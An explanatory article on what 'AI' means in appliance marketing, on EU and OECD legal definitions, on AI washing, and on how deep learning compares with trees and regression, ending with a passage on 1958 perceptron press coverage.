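# The word "AI" in everyday commerce and the public understanding of deep learning

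## What the terms mean and what counts as AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is an umbrella term for machines doing tasks that people think need intelligence, whatever method the machines use. Computer scientists use it for chatbots and programs that recognise faces, and also for older systems that reason from rules typed in by experts. Deep learning, the method behind most of the recent advances, is one branch of the field. Sellers use the term more loosely, for products such as fans, washing machines and toothbrushes, and a product labelled "AI" may contain no deep learning. Whether such a label is false depends on the definition of AI, which differs among engineers, lawmakers and shoppers.

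The online shop Touch of Modern lists the *Smart Air Circulator*, a fan made by Geek Aire, with a "Smart AI Mode" that changes the fan speed as the room temperature changes. A buyer can't tell from this description how the mode works. Either a sensor with one written rule or a model fitted to months of data could do the job. Another maker, Levoit, sells a tower fan that also adjusts its speed to the room temperature, using a built-in sensor, but calls the function "Auto Mode".

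AC Infinity uses the term "AI" to describe one of its fans but not another. It says its Room to Room Fan has an "adaptive AI system" that evens out the temperature between connected rooms, while its desktop fan has "adaptive, temperature-based level controls". The Connectivity Standards Alliance, which certifies smart-home devices, approved both on the same day in November 2025, and they have the same firmware version number. This doesn't prove that both fans run the same program, and balancing two rooms is a somewhat different job from cooling one. But a shopper comparing the two descriptions has only their wording to judge by.

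Owning a product may not help a buyer much in judging whether it uses AI. VnExpress' *Người dùng dần hoài nghi thiết bị gắn mác AI* (2026), a Vietnamese news article on growing doubts about "AI" devices, includes an interview with a buyer who had used a washing machine advertised as having "smart AI" for more than a month. He attributed most of what it did to sensors, automatic modes and presets, and he may have been right, but he had no way of checking. He said some features might use AI, but he could not tell which ones or how they differed from ordinary automation.

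### The basic categories

Five terms cover most of what sellers mean, or could mean, by "AI".

| Term | Meaning | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based automation | A programmer fixes the behaviour in advance | A fan that starts when the room passes 26 degrees |
| Machine learning | Developers fit a program to data instead of writing every rule by hand | A mail filter trained on messages that people marked as spam |
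| Neural network | A machine-learning model made of simple connected units; training adjusts the strength of the connections | A washing machine that uses a small network to estimate the load from motor readings |
| Deep learning | Machine learning with neural networks of many layers, which learn their own intermediate descriptions of the data | A phone that turns speech into text |
| Generative AI | Systems that produce text, images, sound or code | A chatbot that drafts a letter |

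All deep learning uses neural networks, all neural networks belong to machine learning, and machine learning is a part of AI. The reverse is not true. For example, a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions whose cut-off points come from data, is machine learning but does not use a neural network. A neural network with only one layer of units between its input and its output is not deep.

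Generative AI can fall inside or outside deep learning, because the term describes what a system produces rather than how it works. Nearly all of today's generators are deep networks, but a simple program with no network layers can also generate text by counting which words tend to follow each word in a book and using those counts to pick the next one.

Rule-based automation is harder to classify. Few engineers would call a single if-then rule in a fan AI. Yet expert systems, which chain together many rules collected from specialists to reach a diagnosis or recommendation, were a mainstay of AI research for years and still count as AI under European law. A product can therefore use hand-written rules and still count as AI. Appliances also mix methods. A washing machine might weigh its load with a trained model and run everything else on fixed rules, in which case the "AI" in "AI washing machine"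 accurately describes only the weighing.

### Where the name came from

The term "AI" has been broad since its origin. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) suggested that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They would work on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

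The four proposers listed seven topics. Under language, they speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, which suggests programs built from explicit logic. Under "Neuron Nets", they asked how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts, a line of work that led to deep learning. Other topics included the efficiency of calculation, machines that improve themselves, and the possible role of randomness in creative thinking. Minsky had already written his doctoral thesis on neural nets, and Rochester, an IBM engineer, had worked on simulating them. Learning networks were therefore a serious part of the proposal, but the proposers used the name for an aim and did not tie it to any one method.

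The word "AI" never had a precise technical sense, so a seller who applies it to a rule-following product is not distorting one. But the word's history only partly justifies this use. In 1955, McCarthy and colleagues wanted machines to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", and switching an appliance on at a set temperature was not one of those, because thermostats had been doing it for decades.

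### The OECD and EU definitions

Lawmakers cannot define AI only as an aim, because they need to say which systems a rule applies to. They now rely mainly on two official definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. The OECD adds that AI systems differ in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

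Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, repeats the core of the OECD's definition almost word for word. The OECD notes in its last sentence that systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness, but EU lawmakers made both part of the legal definition. Under the Act, an AI system is one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

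The effect of the EU's definition depends on how it is read, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) gives the fullest reading. The Commission, the EU's executive, approved a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted the text on 29 July. Under the guidelines, an AI system must have some autonomy, but this condition is easy to meet: the system need only produce an output without a person controlling or specifying that output. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition says that a system "may" exhibit it. A product whose model never changes after it leaves the factory can therefore be an AI system, and an appliance is not falsely labelled as AI merely because it fails to learn its owner's habits.

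Inference distinguishes AI systems from other software, and the European Commission calls it a "key, indispensable condition". The Commission reads the phrase about inferring how to generate outputs as referring mainly to how the system is built. The test is whether the developers used a technique that derives a model or a procedure from data or from encoded knowledge. The Commission recognises two families of such techniques, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, the second of which includes expert systems. Shoppers therefore can't always tell from a product's behaviour whether it is an AI system. Two fans could behave identically, but only one might qualify because of how its makers arrived at the program.

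The Commission then sets out what it leaves out:

- Basic data processing, meaning software that follows fixed human instructions, such as a database query, an ordinary spreadsheet or a program that averages survey answers. Dashboards that only describe past sales are out as well.
- Classical heuristics, or problem-solving by predefined rules of thumb. The example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula, without learning from data.
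- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, or always predicting the historical mean price of a share.
- Systems that speed up or approximate established mathematical optimisation. Linear and logistic regression appear here, as does a satellite system that uses machine learning to share out bandwidth.

These exclusions do not depend on whether a system learns. The European Commission concedes that some of the simple predictors "technically" rely on machine learning, but it excludes them because of their modest performance. It also treats many years of established use as a sign that a method is only data processing, so a technique's age becomes part of the test. The chess example is odder, because a chess program of this kind uses a search method, and the Commission lists search methods among the logic-based techniques that count as AI. A company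 with a product near the boundary could find support in the document for either classification.

It could not rely on that support in court, because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. When the European Commission published them, it said it would update them as new questions and uses came up. The EU has since adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the rules. AKOS (2026), a Slovenian regulator, dated the adoption to 8 July 2026, with entry into force on 27 July. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the definition of an AI system unchanged.

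### A thermostat, a spam filter and a chatbot

An ordinary thermostat meets most of the definition. It is a machine, it runs unattended, it has an objective (such as keeping the room at 20 degrees), and its decisions change a physical environment. It does not meet the inference requirement, because a person wrote its rule. The Commission does not mention thermostats, but its exclusion of systems that follow fixed, human-written rules fits them, as well as a fan that only responds to a temperature sensor.

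A thermostat that sets a heating schedule based on the household's habits is harder to classify. If the maker trained a model to do this, the device probably counts as AI. If the program just averages last week's settings, it looks much like the Commission's weather example and probably doesn't count.

The spam filter is an easier case because the European Commission uses it as an illustration. Developers train the filter on e-mails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and it then sorts new messages by the patterns it has learned. This is machine learning, so the filter is an AI system whether or not it contains a neural network. Some spam filters use logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted clues and turns the total into a probability, and logistic regression is on the list of exclusions. It is listed in a passage about optimisation, so such a filter most likely still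 counts as AI, but the name of a method is clearly not enough to decide whether a system is AI. A filter that only blocks messages containing words from a fixed list is plain automation.

A chatbot built on a large language model clearly counts as AI. The Commission's examples of machine learning include language models that learn to predict the next token, a fragment of text, and it lists text among the kinds of content that AI systems generate. The chat window on a shop's website may not count, because some of these windows follow rules that people wrote to take the customer through a menu of prepared replies.

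In each case, the product's everyday name covers both devices that pass the legal test for AI and devices that don't. The fan with the "Smart AI Mode" could also fall into either group, because the test depends on how the makers built the control program, and the shop's listing doesn't describe that. Passing the test doesn't show that a product is good, either. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

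### AI washing

If "AI" covers so much, calling a use of the term false takes some care. The usual name for such false use is AI washing, which means misstating the part AI plays in a product or company, typically by overstating it. The term was in use by July 2017, when the technology research firm Gartner (2017) complained that vendors were "applying the AI label a little too indiscriminately". More than a thousand vendors then described themselves as AI vendors or claimed to use AI in their products. Gartner thought the lack of real differences between their offerings was confusing buyers and delaying purchases.

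By 2019, when Axios published *The dangers of "AI washing"*, the complaint covered both products that ran on simple statistics and products in which hidden people did the work. A seller who calls simple statistics AI can at least argue about definitions, as the difficulty of classifying regression shows, but one who passes off human labour as software cannot. DW's *AI washing* (2024) describes a case closer to the first kind, in which a vacuum cleaner advertised as running on advanced AI has only a simple sensor to keep it from bumping into furniture.

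Gartner modelled the term "AI washing" on greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) describes greenwashing as trading on environmental virtue and AI washing as trading on the prestige of a technology that signals innovation. In both cases, the buyer cannot see what the seller is making claims about, such as a factory's emissions or the code in a fan, and has to rely on the seller or an outside checker. Fortune (2026) carried the argument that a general lack of third-party verification makes AI washing "trivially easy", and that existing audits range from extensive testing to a review of the company's own paperwork.

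The comparison is also limited because an inspector can measure a factory's emissions in tonnes, but no such unit exists for how much AI a product contains. Christoph Lütge, of the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, told DW that companies find AI easier to hype because people use the term in so many ways. Real AI is also cheap to access. Trần Viết Quân, a software founder, told VnExpress that open-source models and online services now let many businesses add some AI to a product, which makes it harder to tell a working application from an inflated one.

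An AI feature can be useless even when the claims made about it are true. Wille (2026), in *When Can We Exit the AI Toothbrush Era?*, describes a Dyson toothbrush that uses a camera to find the gaps between teeth and shoots water into them, and a Philips model that apparently uses AI models to switch between brushing modes. He calls the idea a gimmick because AI will do little for anyone's teeth, an objection that would hold even if the advertising were accurate. Critics often conflate this complaint with AI washing, but evidence that a feature is useless is not evidence that the claims about its AI are false, or vice versa.

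Companies can also understate or hide their use of AI, which *AI-washing* (2025) calls "deceptive denial", as distinct from "deceptive boasting", or overstating it. A firm might have reason to hide its use of AI where customers want human work, as in illustration. Consumers in that research judged denial more harshly than an honest statement that a company used no AI, but boasting had no such effect. The suggested reason is that people already expect brands to exaggerate.

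In 2026 another meaning of "AI washing" became common. Executives who cut jobs sometimes say AI made the workers unnecessary, and critics who doubt the explanation call that AI washing too. J.P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told The Daily Upside that such cuts are often financial decisions for which AI serves as a scapegoat, and that chief executives like the story because it makes them sound innovative. In both uses the company overstates what AI does, but here the claim is about the reason for job cuts. A company could be wrong about that reason and still sell products that contain neural networks. A count of "AI washing" in the 2026 press will therefore mix complaints about products with complaints about job cuts unless someone separates them by hand.

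## How deep learning differs from other machine learning

Very different kinds of programs often give nearly the same answer on an easy household job. In an invented example, a washing machine sets its washing time using two sensors, one for the weight of the load and one for the cloudiness of the water, measured from 0 (clear) to 1 (opaque). For a 5-kilogram load and a cloudiness of 0.6, a written rule, a linear regression, a decision tree and a small neural network all give a time between 55 and 60 minutes. The programs differ in where their numbers come from, and the differences grow once the maker replaces the cloudiness sensor with a camera.

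### Four programs for one wash

An engineer could write the rule by hand as 45 minutes, plus 10 if t is above 0.5. That gives 55 minutes. She may have washed hundreds of shirts before choosing those numbers, but no procedure fitted them to data, so this is rule-based automation.

For the other programs, the maker first collects records of past washes, each with a weight, a cloudiness and the number of minutes the load needed to come out clean. Linear regression multiplies each reading by a fixed number and adds up the results. Engineers call these multipliers weights, which have nothing to do with the weight of the laundry. The method picks the values that make the squared errors over all the records as small as possible. Suppose it produces this formula:

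minutes = 20 + 4w + 30t

For this load, that is 20 + 20 + 18 = 58 minutes. Each extra kilogram adds four minutes, however dirty the water is.

A decision tree can treat clear and filthy water differently. Training tries many cut-off points and keeps the one that best separates short washes from long ones, then does the same within each group. Suppose the first split falls at a cloudiness of 0.5, and loads at or below it get 45 minutes. A second split divides the cloudier loads at 4 kilograms, with 50 minutes for the lighter ones and 60 for the heavier ones. This load gets 60 minutes. Someone who read only the finished program code could not tell whether the cut-offs came from the engineer or from the data.

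The small neural network has two units between its input and its output, which engineers call hidden units:

h1 = max(0, w - 4)

h2 = max(0, t - 0.5)

minutes = 45 + 5h1 + 80h2

The expression "max(0, ...)" means a unit gives zero until its reading passes a threshold, after which its output rises steadily. Here h1 is 1 and h2 is 0.1, so the wash takes 45 + 5 + 8 = 58 minutes. Without the bend at the threshold, the network would be just another linear regression, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

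The regression and the network agree on this load, but not on others:

| Program | 3 kg, cloudiness 0.2 | 5 kg, cloudiness 0.6 | 8 kg, cloudiness 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| Linear regression | 38 | 58 | 79 |
| Decision tree | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Small neural network | 45 | 58 | 97 |

The predicted times for the heavy, dirty load range from 55 to 97 minutes. If the records contain few loads like it, the data give little reason to trust any of these predictions. The tree cannot predict more than 60 minutes because that is the largest value it stores, whereas the network's prediction keeps rising as loads get heavier and dirtier, at the rate it fitted to ordinary loads.

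### How training changes the numbers

Networks get their numbers through gradient descent, a procedure that makes many small corrections, each in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the 5-kilogram load actually needed 62 minutes, so the network's prediction of 58 was 4 minutes short. Training uses a single number, called the loss, to measure how bad this error is. A common choice is half the squared error, which here is half of 4 squared, or 8.

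The next step is to calculate how slightly raising each number in the network would change the loss. With this loss, the slope with respect to the prediction is the prediction minus the target, 58 - 62 = -4. The "half" is in the formula to keep this slope simple. The slope for each number in the output layer is -4 times whatever that number multiplies. Training subtracts from each number its slope times a step size, here 0.1.

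| Number in the output layer | Multiplies | Slope | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | -4 | 45 | 45.4 |
| Weight on h1 | 1 | -4 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Weight on h2 | 0.1 | -0.4 | 80 | 80.04 |

The new prediction is 45.4 + 5.4 + 8.004, or about 58.8 minutes, and the loss falls from 8 to about 5.1. The weight on h2 barely changes because h2 was almost zero for this load and contributed little to the error. Training repeats such steps over thousands of records, usually many times, rather than jumping straight to 62, because one load may be unusual.

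Training can also adjust the thresholds, 4 and 0.5, usually by backpropagation, which carries the slope backwards through the network and multiplies it by the weights along the way. In this network, the slope at the cloudiness threshold is 4 x 80 = 320, so a step size of 0.1 would move the threshold much too far, from 0.5 to -31.5. Engineers avoid this by rescaling the inputs to similar ranges and taking much smaller steps. In a network with many layers, repeated multiplication can make the slopes grow very large or shrink to almost nothing, which is one reason deep networks were hard to train for a long time.

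Gradient descent can also fit models outside deep learning, such as linear regression, but it does not suit ordinary decision trees. Moving a tree's cut-off slightly usually changes none of its predictions, so the slope of the error is zero.

The washing machine's network has only one hidden layer, so it is not deep. A second hidden layer would take h1 and h2 as input instead of the raw readings, and one of its units could respond mainly to loads that are both heavy and dirty. But with only two readings, extra layers would add very little. A network this small runs on a cheap chip, so makers could sell "neuro" appliances long before deep learning became practical.

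### Why a camera changes the problem

Now suppose the maker replaces the cloudiness sensor with a camera pointed at the laundry. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 224 x 224 x 3 = 150,528 numbers. Unlike the cloudiness reading, none of these numbers has a meaning on its own. If someone moves a shirt by a centimetre, a large share of them change even though the shirt is just as dirty.

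Linear regression handles photos of laundry badly because it ties each weight to one position in the picture. Learning to detect a stain in the top left corner doesn't help it detect the same stain in the bottom right. A decision tree on raw pixels has the same problem, because the redness of one pixel is almost no help in identifying a pile of laundry.

In the older solution, an engineer wrote code to compute features and passed only those to a simple model. She might use the share of brown pixels as a measure of mud, but this fails on a brown towel. She could compare each brown patch with the cloth around it, but then a printed pattern or a shadow in a fold counts as dirt. Every fix brings new exceptions, and the lighting varies from one customer's laundry room to another.

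Researchers designed much better features than this. SIFT (Scale Invariant Feature Transform) describes distinctive points in a picture so that a program can find them again at another size or angle, and HOG (Histogram of Oriented Gradients) counts the directions of edges in small patches. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites both as hand-designed features that learned ones have replaced. It describes a similar change in language processing, where learned networks replaced approaches based on grammar.

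The learned replacement for SIFT and HOG is the convolution, a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture. A grid that responds to a dark edge therefore does so wherever the edge is. A grid of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights and a constant, so a layer with 64 such grids has only 1,792 numbers to train. A layer of 64 units that each connect to every value in the picture would have about 9.6 million.

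A deep network is a stack of these layers, each working on the output of the one before it. In a trained picture network, the first layer typically responds to edges and changes of colour. Later layers combine these into textures, such as the weave of a towel, and still later ones respond to larger things, such as a collar or a stain. Nobody programs this sequence; the maker supplies pictures and the right answers, such as "62 minutes" or "grass stain", and backpropagation adjusts all the layers together to reduce the error in the final output. Deep learning differs from the other methods mainly in that training produces the features as well as the final formula.

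People still choose the number of layers and the pictures, and decide which answers count as right. They need far more examples than they would for a regression on two readings. However, a manufacturer can start with a network that someone else has trained on millions of general pictures and adjust it to laundry.

### Random forests and gradient boosting

Many products sold as "AI" work on tabular data, such as sensor readings, bank records or customer lists, rather than on pictures or sentences. Each column in a table already has a meaning. For this kind of data, the main alternatives to deep learning are methods that combine many decision trees.

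A single tree has an awkward weakness. With few splits it is crude, and with many it fits the accidents of its training data. *A Survey on Deep Tabular Learning* (2024) describes how deep trees tend to memorise the training data, noise included, and then predict poorly on new cases. ("Deep" here means many splits in a row, and has nothing to do with deep learning.)

A random forest trains each of its trees on a different random sample of the records, and usually allows only a random selection of features at each split. It then averages the trees' predictions. If three trees predict 60, 54 and 63 minutes for the 5-kilogram load, the forest predicts 59. The trees' errors differ somewhat, so averaging cancels part of them.

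Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another. Suppose the average wash in the records takes 50 minutes. Boosting starts by predicting 50 for every load, which is 12 minutes short for the load that needed 62. It then fits a small tree to the errors of all the loads, and this tree might predict that heavy, dirty loads like this one need 10 minutes more. Boosting adds only a fraction of that correction, say 0.3, so the prediction for this load rises to 53. The error for this load is now 9 minutes. The next tree fits the remaining errors of all the loads, and the process repeats for perhaps several hundred trees.

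The "gradient" in gradient boosting is the same slope used to train the network. When the loss is half the squared error, the error that each new tree fits is this slope with its sign reversed. Training changes the network's existing numbers based on the slope, while boosting uses it to build another tree and leaves the earlier trees unchanged.

Most practitioners use the software packages XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost for boosting. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026), a Google report on a rival method, attributes the success of tree ensembles to splits that use one column at a time. Such splits work on a mixture of numbers and categories, can handle missing values and do not depend on the scale of a column. For example, a split at 4 kilograms separates the same loads as a split at 4,000 grams.

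A seller can truthfully advertise boosted trees as machine learning, but not as deep learning.

### Data, cost, explanations and failures

The table gives rough orders of magnitude, which vary a lot from task to task.

| Method | Data | Computing | Can a person follow an answer? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Only the engineer's own trials | Almost none | Yes | A case that the engineer did not foresee |
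| Linear regression | Tens or hundreds of rows with good features | Almost none | Yes | Bends and jumps in the data |
| Random forest or boosted trees | Hundreds of rows or more, with good features | Seconds to hours on an ordinary processor | Only with extra tools | Flat answers beyond the range of the training data |
| Deep network for pictures or sound | Thousands of examples or more, or a network already trained on other data | Usually a graphics processor for training | Hardly | Confident errors on unfamiliar input |

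Hollmann and colleagues illustrated some of these failures by fitting several methods to simple curves. Linear regression failed badly on many of them. An ordinary neural network did poorly on curves with sudden jumps, such as a step. CatBoost approximated every curve with flat pieces, which produced visible errors but no severe ones.

The failures of an image network are harder to foresee because nobody chose the features it uses. If most of the muddy football shirts in the training pictures lay on a green bath mat, the network may have learned to detect the mat instead of the mud. The maker might not find out until customers with green mats complain about long washes.

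The computation needed to run a program matters more to an appliance maker than the computation needed to train it, because every machine needs a chip that can run the program. The two-split tree needs at most two comparisons per wash. A single layer of 64 convolutions needs about 87 million multiplications for one picture, and a deep network has many layers. A phone can handle that without much difficulty, but it is a lot for the controller in a cheap fan.

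Predictions can be hard to explain even without deep learning. For the regression, an engineer can say that 20 of the 58 minutes come from the load, 18 from the dirt and 20 from the constant. Nobody can read five hundred boosted trees this way, so analysts use tools such as SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, argue that tree ensembles often remain easier to audit than large pretrained networks, because analysts have well-established ways of examining them. Predictions about pictures are even harder to explain, because the contribution from one of 150,528 colour values means very little to a person.

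### Deep learning on tabular data

For about twenty years, the standard advice for tabular data was to use tree-based models. The best-known evidence comes from Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* They compiled 45 datasets and cut the larger training sets down to 10,000 rows. They tried about 400 combinations of settings for each method and dataset, because poor tuning alone can make a method look bad. The tree-based models outperformed the deep networks however long the search ran, and trained faster.

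Their experiments on why the trees did better are more useful than the ranking. When they smoothed out the irregularities in the training answers, the trees lost much of their accuracy and the networks hardly any, which suggests that the networks had never fitted those irregularities. Useless columns harmed ordinary networks more than trees. They also rotated the data, replacing the columns with mixtures of them. In the washing machine example, "load" and "cloudiness" might become "0.8 times load plus 0.6 times cloudiness" and a second such mixture. After the rotation, the networks outperformed the trees. Trees benefit when each column has its own meaning, which is usual in tables but not in pictures.

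The study left out a good deal, including missing values, very small tables and categorical variables with many possible values. Its ranking is also out of date, though many articles still repeat it.

Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN in *Nature* in January 2025. It is a tabular foundation model, a large network that is trained once and can then be applied to new tables. They trained it on around 100 million artificial tables, which a program generated from random chains of cause and effect. The program hid some of the answers in each table, and training adjusted the network to fill them in. Training took two weeks on eight graphics processors.

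Using TabPFN involves no further training. For the washing machine, the maker would feed in a thousand past washes with their correct times, together with a new load whose time is missing. The network would produce the missing time in one pass, without changing its weights. On datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest older methods that Hollmann and colleagues had tuned for four hours. On classification tasks, TabPFN scored 0.952 after tuning, against 0.822 for CatBoost, on a scale where 1 is the best method on each dataset and 0 the worst. This kind of scale exaggerates small differences, so the scores are a better guide to how regularly TabPFN won than to how large its lead was.

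Later in 2025, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues introduced *TabArena*, a public ranking that they keep updating. They reviewed 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks on tables. At launch, ordinary deep networks matched or beat boosted trees if users tuned the networks and combined several versions of them. Foundation models led on the smaller tables.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess, so a method with a 400-point lead should win about ten out of eleven comparisons. In September 2026, Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, reported a rating of 1866 for its newest standard version in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). The best tree method, a tuned combination of LightGBM models, had a rating of 1404. By the Elo formula, TabPFN-3.5 should win about 93% of comparisons between the two.

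Tuning and training LightGBM took 417 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with 1.8 seconds for TabPFN-3.5. With default settings, LightGBM trains about as quickly as TabPFN-3.5, but its rating drops to 1178. Trees are faster at making predictions once trained. CatBoost with default settings needs 0.02 seconds for 1,000 predictions, while TabPFN-3.5, using a graphics processor, needs 0.44 seconds. Prior Labs timed the foundation models again after removing some overhead but kept the older timings for the trees, so the speed comparison is only approximate.

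At least two of TabArena's maintainers work for Prior Labs, so Prior Labs' results there call for some caution. But its competitors also rank foundation models above tuned trees. Google's TabFM, a network with about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers), rates far above tuned trees, and *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) puts the strongest foundation models well ahead of them on two broad benchmarks. These reports also come from developers of foundation models, though the developers compete with one another and use the same public datasets.

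#### Where trees and ordinary networks still do well

TabArena splits each dataset at random, so the test rows resemble the training rows. An appliance maker faces a harder task, because it fits a program to washes from some households and sells the machine to others, with different water, clothes and habits. Researchers call such data grouped. *Beyond IID* (2026) deliberately tested grouped data, predictions about later periods and very large tables, using 11 models and 142 datasets. Foundation models won or tied on about 70% of the datasets. Tuned trees and ordinary networks did better on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, so this result went against their employer's interest.

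Part of it is already out of date, because three months later Prior Labs' new version ranked first overall on a reduced version of the same benchmark. On the grouped, time-ordered and large datasets, tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still came out ahead, though by less than before, so neural networks rather than tree methods led there too.

*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found much closer results. It collected 3,030 datasets, mostly by automatic screening with a language model, and compared all the methods on the 1,815 that were small enough for an early version of TabPFN. Trees did best on 31.6% of these, ordinary networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. However, the study counted the best result from several tree models and from several networks, but included only one TabPFN model, which still had the best average rank. That version was also several releases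 older than the one that leads TabArena. The study is more useful for showing where each method does well. Trees tended to do best on columns with lopsided distributions, such as incomes, and networks on larger tables with many categories.

In the same study, when Jiang and colleagues drew random samples of fewer than 50 datasets, the ranking of methods varied widely, and some tree methods and ordinary networks occasionally came first. A company that tests its product on just five datasets can probably choose ones on which its favourite method wins.

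Results from single fields vary for the same reason. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting which borrowers default, and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much the lender then loses. In medicine, Shaktah and colleagues compared TabPFN 2.5 with twelve established methods on twelve clinical tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient survives five years. TabPFN beat the best established method on only two tasks, and its median running time was 5.5 times as long. Beating the best of twelve methods on each task is a demanding standard, however, and most of the gaps were within 0.02 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, a difference a hospital would hardly notice.

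In *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical tables, a foundation model came first on ten tasks about single cells, but it was the only foundation model in the top seven. LightGBM came second, and boosted trees needed less computation. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) likewise found XGBoost the best choice at the lowest computing budgets, where it needed less than 0.3 seconds, while foundation models did better at higher budgets. Foundation models also vary widely in speed: according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), the ten best entries on TabArena take from under 0.1 to over 8 seconds to make 1,000 predictions.

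These networks may not need all their depth. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that dropping half of the twelve layers in TabPFN's second version lowered the score on a diabetes dataset only from 0.844 to 0.841, and most of the other scores changed just as little. Columns in a table already have meanings, so the layers may have less to build than they do with a picture.

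Taken together, the benchmarks no longer support the old rule that trees beat deep learning on tables. By late 2026, the most accurate method on a typical small or medium-sized table is usually a deep network that someone else has already trained. Boosted trees are often close behind, and remain attractive when speed, cheap hardware or easy auditing matters more than a small gain in accuracy. A seller who advertises deep learning for tabular data may therefore be offering a real improvement, but buyers can't tell from the label how large it is.

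### Which products need deep learning

Deep learning is hard to replace in products that interpret or generate pictures, recordings or free text. It has outperformed methods based on hand-designed features at these tasks for years. A washing machine that recognises garments by camera needs a deep network, as does a smart speaker that understands ordinary sentences.

Deep learning is optional on tabular data. A bank with thousands of past loans may well gain from a foundation model, because slightly better predictions on many loans are worth money. An appliance that sets a time from two readings gains very little. TabPFN-3.5, one such foundation model, has 220 million parameters, while a two-split decision tree for the appliance consists of two cut-offs and three time settings. The licence for the free version of TabPFN-3.5 also forbids commercial use, so an appliance maker would need a separate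 agreement to put it in its machines.

### What a buyer can tell from outside

A washing machine that displays 58 minutes could equally be using the linear regression or the small network. If a buyer ran dozens of loads and plotted the times, large jumps would suggest a written rule or a single tree, and a steady slope would suggest a regression or a network. But several hundred boosted trees produce steps so small that they look like a slope, especially on a display that shows only whole minutes. However many loads the buyer ran, the times would not show whether an engineer set the tree's cut-offs or an algorithm learned them from data.

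The maker can also use deep learning without putting a network in the machine. It could run a deep network at the factory for every combination of load, from 0 to 8 kilograms in steps of 0.1, and cloudiness, in steps of 0.01, and store the resulting washing times. The washing machine would then contain only a list of 8,181 times, and looking one up takes no intelligence, even though deep learning produced the list.

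A product's inputs and task are better clues to whether it uses deep learning than its behaviour. A product that transcribes speech or names the objects in a photograph almost certainly uses deep learning, either on its own chip or on the maker's servers. A fan whose only input is the room temperature gives a deep network almost nothing to work on, so the owner is unlikely to notice any benefit if it contains one. A camera alone doesn't prove that a product uses deep learning, because a simple program can use one just to measure brightness. Adapting to the owner is also a poor clue, since a thermostat can do that by averaging last week's settings.

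## What newspapers and advertisements show since 1958

Buyers who can't tell how a product works by looking at it have to rely on what other people write about it. Newspapers, trade magazines and advertisements have described learning machines since 1958, so historians can compare the promises with what the machines did. These texts are good evidence of what researchers, companies and journalists told the public, but not of what the public believed, because readers who were indifferent to a headline left no record of their reaction.

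### The perceptron in 1958

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which funded his work, presented the perceptron, an early neural network, to reporters. It ran as a simulation on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer. The *New York Times* of 8 July reported that the computer received cards with a square on either the left or the right. It did not distinguish between them for the first fifty trials, then began to register one letter for the left squares and another for the right.

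The same article reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes part of the headline, "Embryo of Computer Designed to Read and Grow Wiser", and attributes the prediction about conscious machines to Rosenblatt himself. Five days later the *Times* ran a second headline, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* applies that headline to the Mark I Perceptron, a room-size machine with 400 light sensors that engineers had not yet completed.

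These claims came from Rosenblatt, not the journalists. In his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". He wrote that it would identify its surroundings without any human training or control.

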